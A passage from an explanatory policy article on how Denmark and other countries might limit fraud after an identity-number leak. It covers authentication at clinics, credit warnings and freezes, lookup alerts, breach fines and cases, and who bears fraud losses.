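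Treating numbers as public requires every organisation to find each place where a name and number are enough to, for example, get test results, buy on credit or reset a password, and to ask for something else there. The state does not have to publish the numbers. In October 2026 the Danish security agency suggested MitID, or a one-time code sent to a phone number or email address that the organisation already has on file. For particular changes that affect money or security, it recommends that the customer come in person with identification (B.T.). Organisations should count a new phone number as such a change, because otherwise an impostor could register their own phone and receive the codes.

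If sending a code and reading it back adds 30 seconds to a call, a clinic that takes 60 such calls a day loses half an hour. Some patients also have no phone number on file.

Denmark would do better to spend money on helping clinics stop relying on identity numbers than on replacing everyone's number. The best argument for replacement is that it would take effect on a fixed date, even at clinics that never read the agency's advice. If the numbers stay the same, each clinic remains exposed until it changes its own procedures, which the agency can only recommend. But new numbers protect people less after every leak, while a clinic that has stopped relying on the numbers is protected against past and future leaks. Replacement makes more sense for individuals targeted by a particular enemy or fraudster, which is roughly how South Korea uses it.

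### Locks, warnings and alerts

While organisations still accept leaked details, people need ways to protect themselves. These differ mostly in who has to do something.

| Protection | Who must act | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Credit warning on a Danish CPR record | The person sets it, and each lender must choose to receive it | Loans from lenders that do not receive it |
| Credit freeze in the United States | The person asks each of the three big credit bureaus, which must then withhold the file | Creditors that do not consult a bureau |
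| Identity Protection PIN | The taxpayer requests it, and the IRS checks returns for it | Everything except federal tax returns |
| Alert when somebody consults a record | The registry sends it, and the person reads it and objects | The data that the lookup already revealed |
| Quick repudiation | The person reports the fraud, and the creditor must stop collecting | The money that the creditor has already paid out |

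Danes aged 15 or over can put a credit warning on their CPR record online, which alerts lenders to check identity with special care. The official guidance, borger.dk's *Credit warning*, says that companies decide whether to receive the warnings and that many would have to adapt their computer systems first. The warning may make it harder for the holder to borrow, but they can remove it before applying for a loan.

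An American credit freeze is stronger because it doesn't depend on the lender's goodwill. A lender that consults the bureau gets no file and will normally refuse the loan. Since 2018 freezes have been free, and a bureau must lift one within an hour of an online or telephone request. Denmark could come close to this by requiring every lender to check for warnings. It could also turn the warnings on by default and let people turn them off when they want to borrow. That would protect the many people who never hear of the scheme, but it would inconvenience anyone buying on credit.

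Residents would get too many alerts if a registry told them about every lookup. The Danish register handles several hundred million requests a year. Even 300 million would mean about 50 alerts per resident, nearly one a week, mostly for routine lookups by tax offices and hospitals. An alert when a private company looks somebody up for the first time would be rarer and more useful. The registry must send it to a contact address that a caller with leaked details can't change.

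Victims need to be able to quickly disown loans and accounts opened in their names. American credit bureaus must block entries caused by identity theft within four business days of receiving the victim's report and the necessary proof. In many countries, victims write to each creditor separately. A single report that reached every lender would be better, like the system South Korea has planned for number changes. Dishonest borrowers would also use it to disown real debts, so a report should do no more than pause collection while the lender shows who took out the loan.

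Stronger authentication makes it harder for some victims to dispute a fraudulent loan. If the application used only their name and identity number, they can say that anyone could have typed them. If their private key approved the loan, they have to explain how a fraudster came to use it.

### Who pays and who answers

In the EU, an organisation must report a serious leak to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, and must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The Danish office met that deadline after the September breach.

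Companies can face large fines for leaking personal data. South Korea's fines and penalties over personal data came to 167.7 billion won in 2025, and reports of leaks rose by 46 per cent, according to Asia Economy's *Personal Information Leaks Surge 46% Last Year... Fines Soar 2.7 Times*. Most of the total came from SK Telecom, a mobile operator, which the regulator fined about 134.8 billion won over a leak affecting some 23 million subscribers. That fine, which went to the state, was about 5,800 won, or four dollars, per subscriber.

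Fining a public registry mostly moves money from one part of the state to another, so responsibility there tends to fall on individuals. After hackers took the data of 1.2 million people from Latvia's road traffic agency, the president called for the agency's leaders to go. The supervisory board resigned on 19 August 2026, and the agency's chief, Aivars Aksenoks, said he would leave after helping with the investigation. The national computer security team found that the agency had not met several mandatory requirements. Aksenoks said Tet, the contractor that monitored part of the network, had failed to raise the alarm. Tet replied that investigators must first establish how the attackers got in, and that it looked after only part of the system. Resignations don't help the people whose data was taken, though they may make other agency heads more careful.

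Fraud losses arise later, when a bank or shop accepts the stolen details. A forged signature generally doesn't bind the person named, so in principle the lender loses the money. In practice, some victims pay or spend months disputing the debt, which affects how carefully lenders check identities.

The hypothetical bank with 100,000 applications a year accepts 980 false ones after a leak, and a real document check would stop about 960 of them. The average British loss from third-party application fraud was £760 in 2025, so the check would save about £730,000. Suppose it costs £2 for each of the 98,000 applicants who pass the record check, or £196,000 in total. The document check would also turn away about 1,940 honest people, so it would pay for itself unless each of them is worth more than about £275 to the bank. If the bank could recover half its losses from the people whose names the forgers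 used, that threshold would drop to about £87, and many banks would sensibly do without the check.

Lawmakers have begun to make firms bear losses from fraud they could have prevented, mostly in payments. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most customers tricked into making a transfer, up to £85,000. The firm that received the money pays half, so a bank that opens accounts for impostors now shares the loss. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a transfer, and a bank that fails to do so must refund any payment that goes to the wrong account as a result. Denmark, which is outside the euro, has until July 2027. EU negotiators provisionally agreed in November 2025 that payment firms should also refund customers whom criminals deceive by posing as the firm.

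These rules don't cover a clinic or telephone company that gives information to the wrong caller, but data protection law can. In 2019 the German regulator fined the telephone company 1&1 €9.55 million because its call centre gave out customer data to callers who supplied a name and date of birth. One of them was a customer's former partner, who obtained his new phone number. A court cut the fine to €900,000 the next year but agreed that the check had been too weak. Anyone holding the September list has the date of birth of nearly everyone on it, because a CPR number begins with one.
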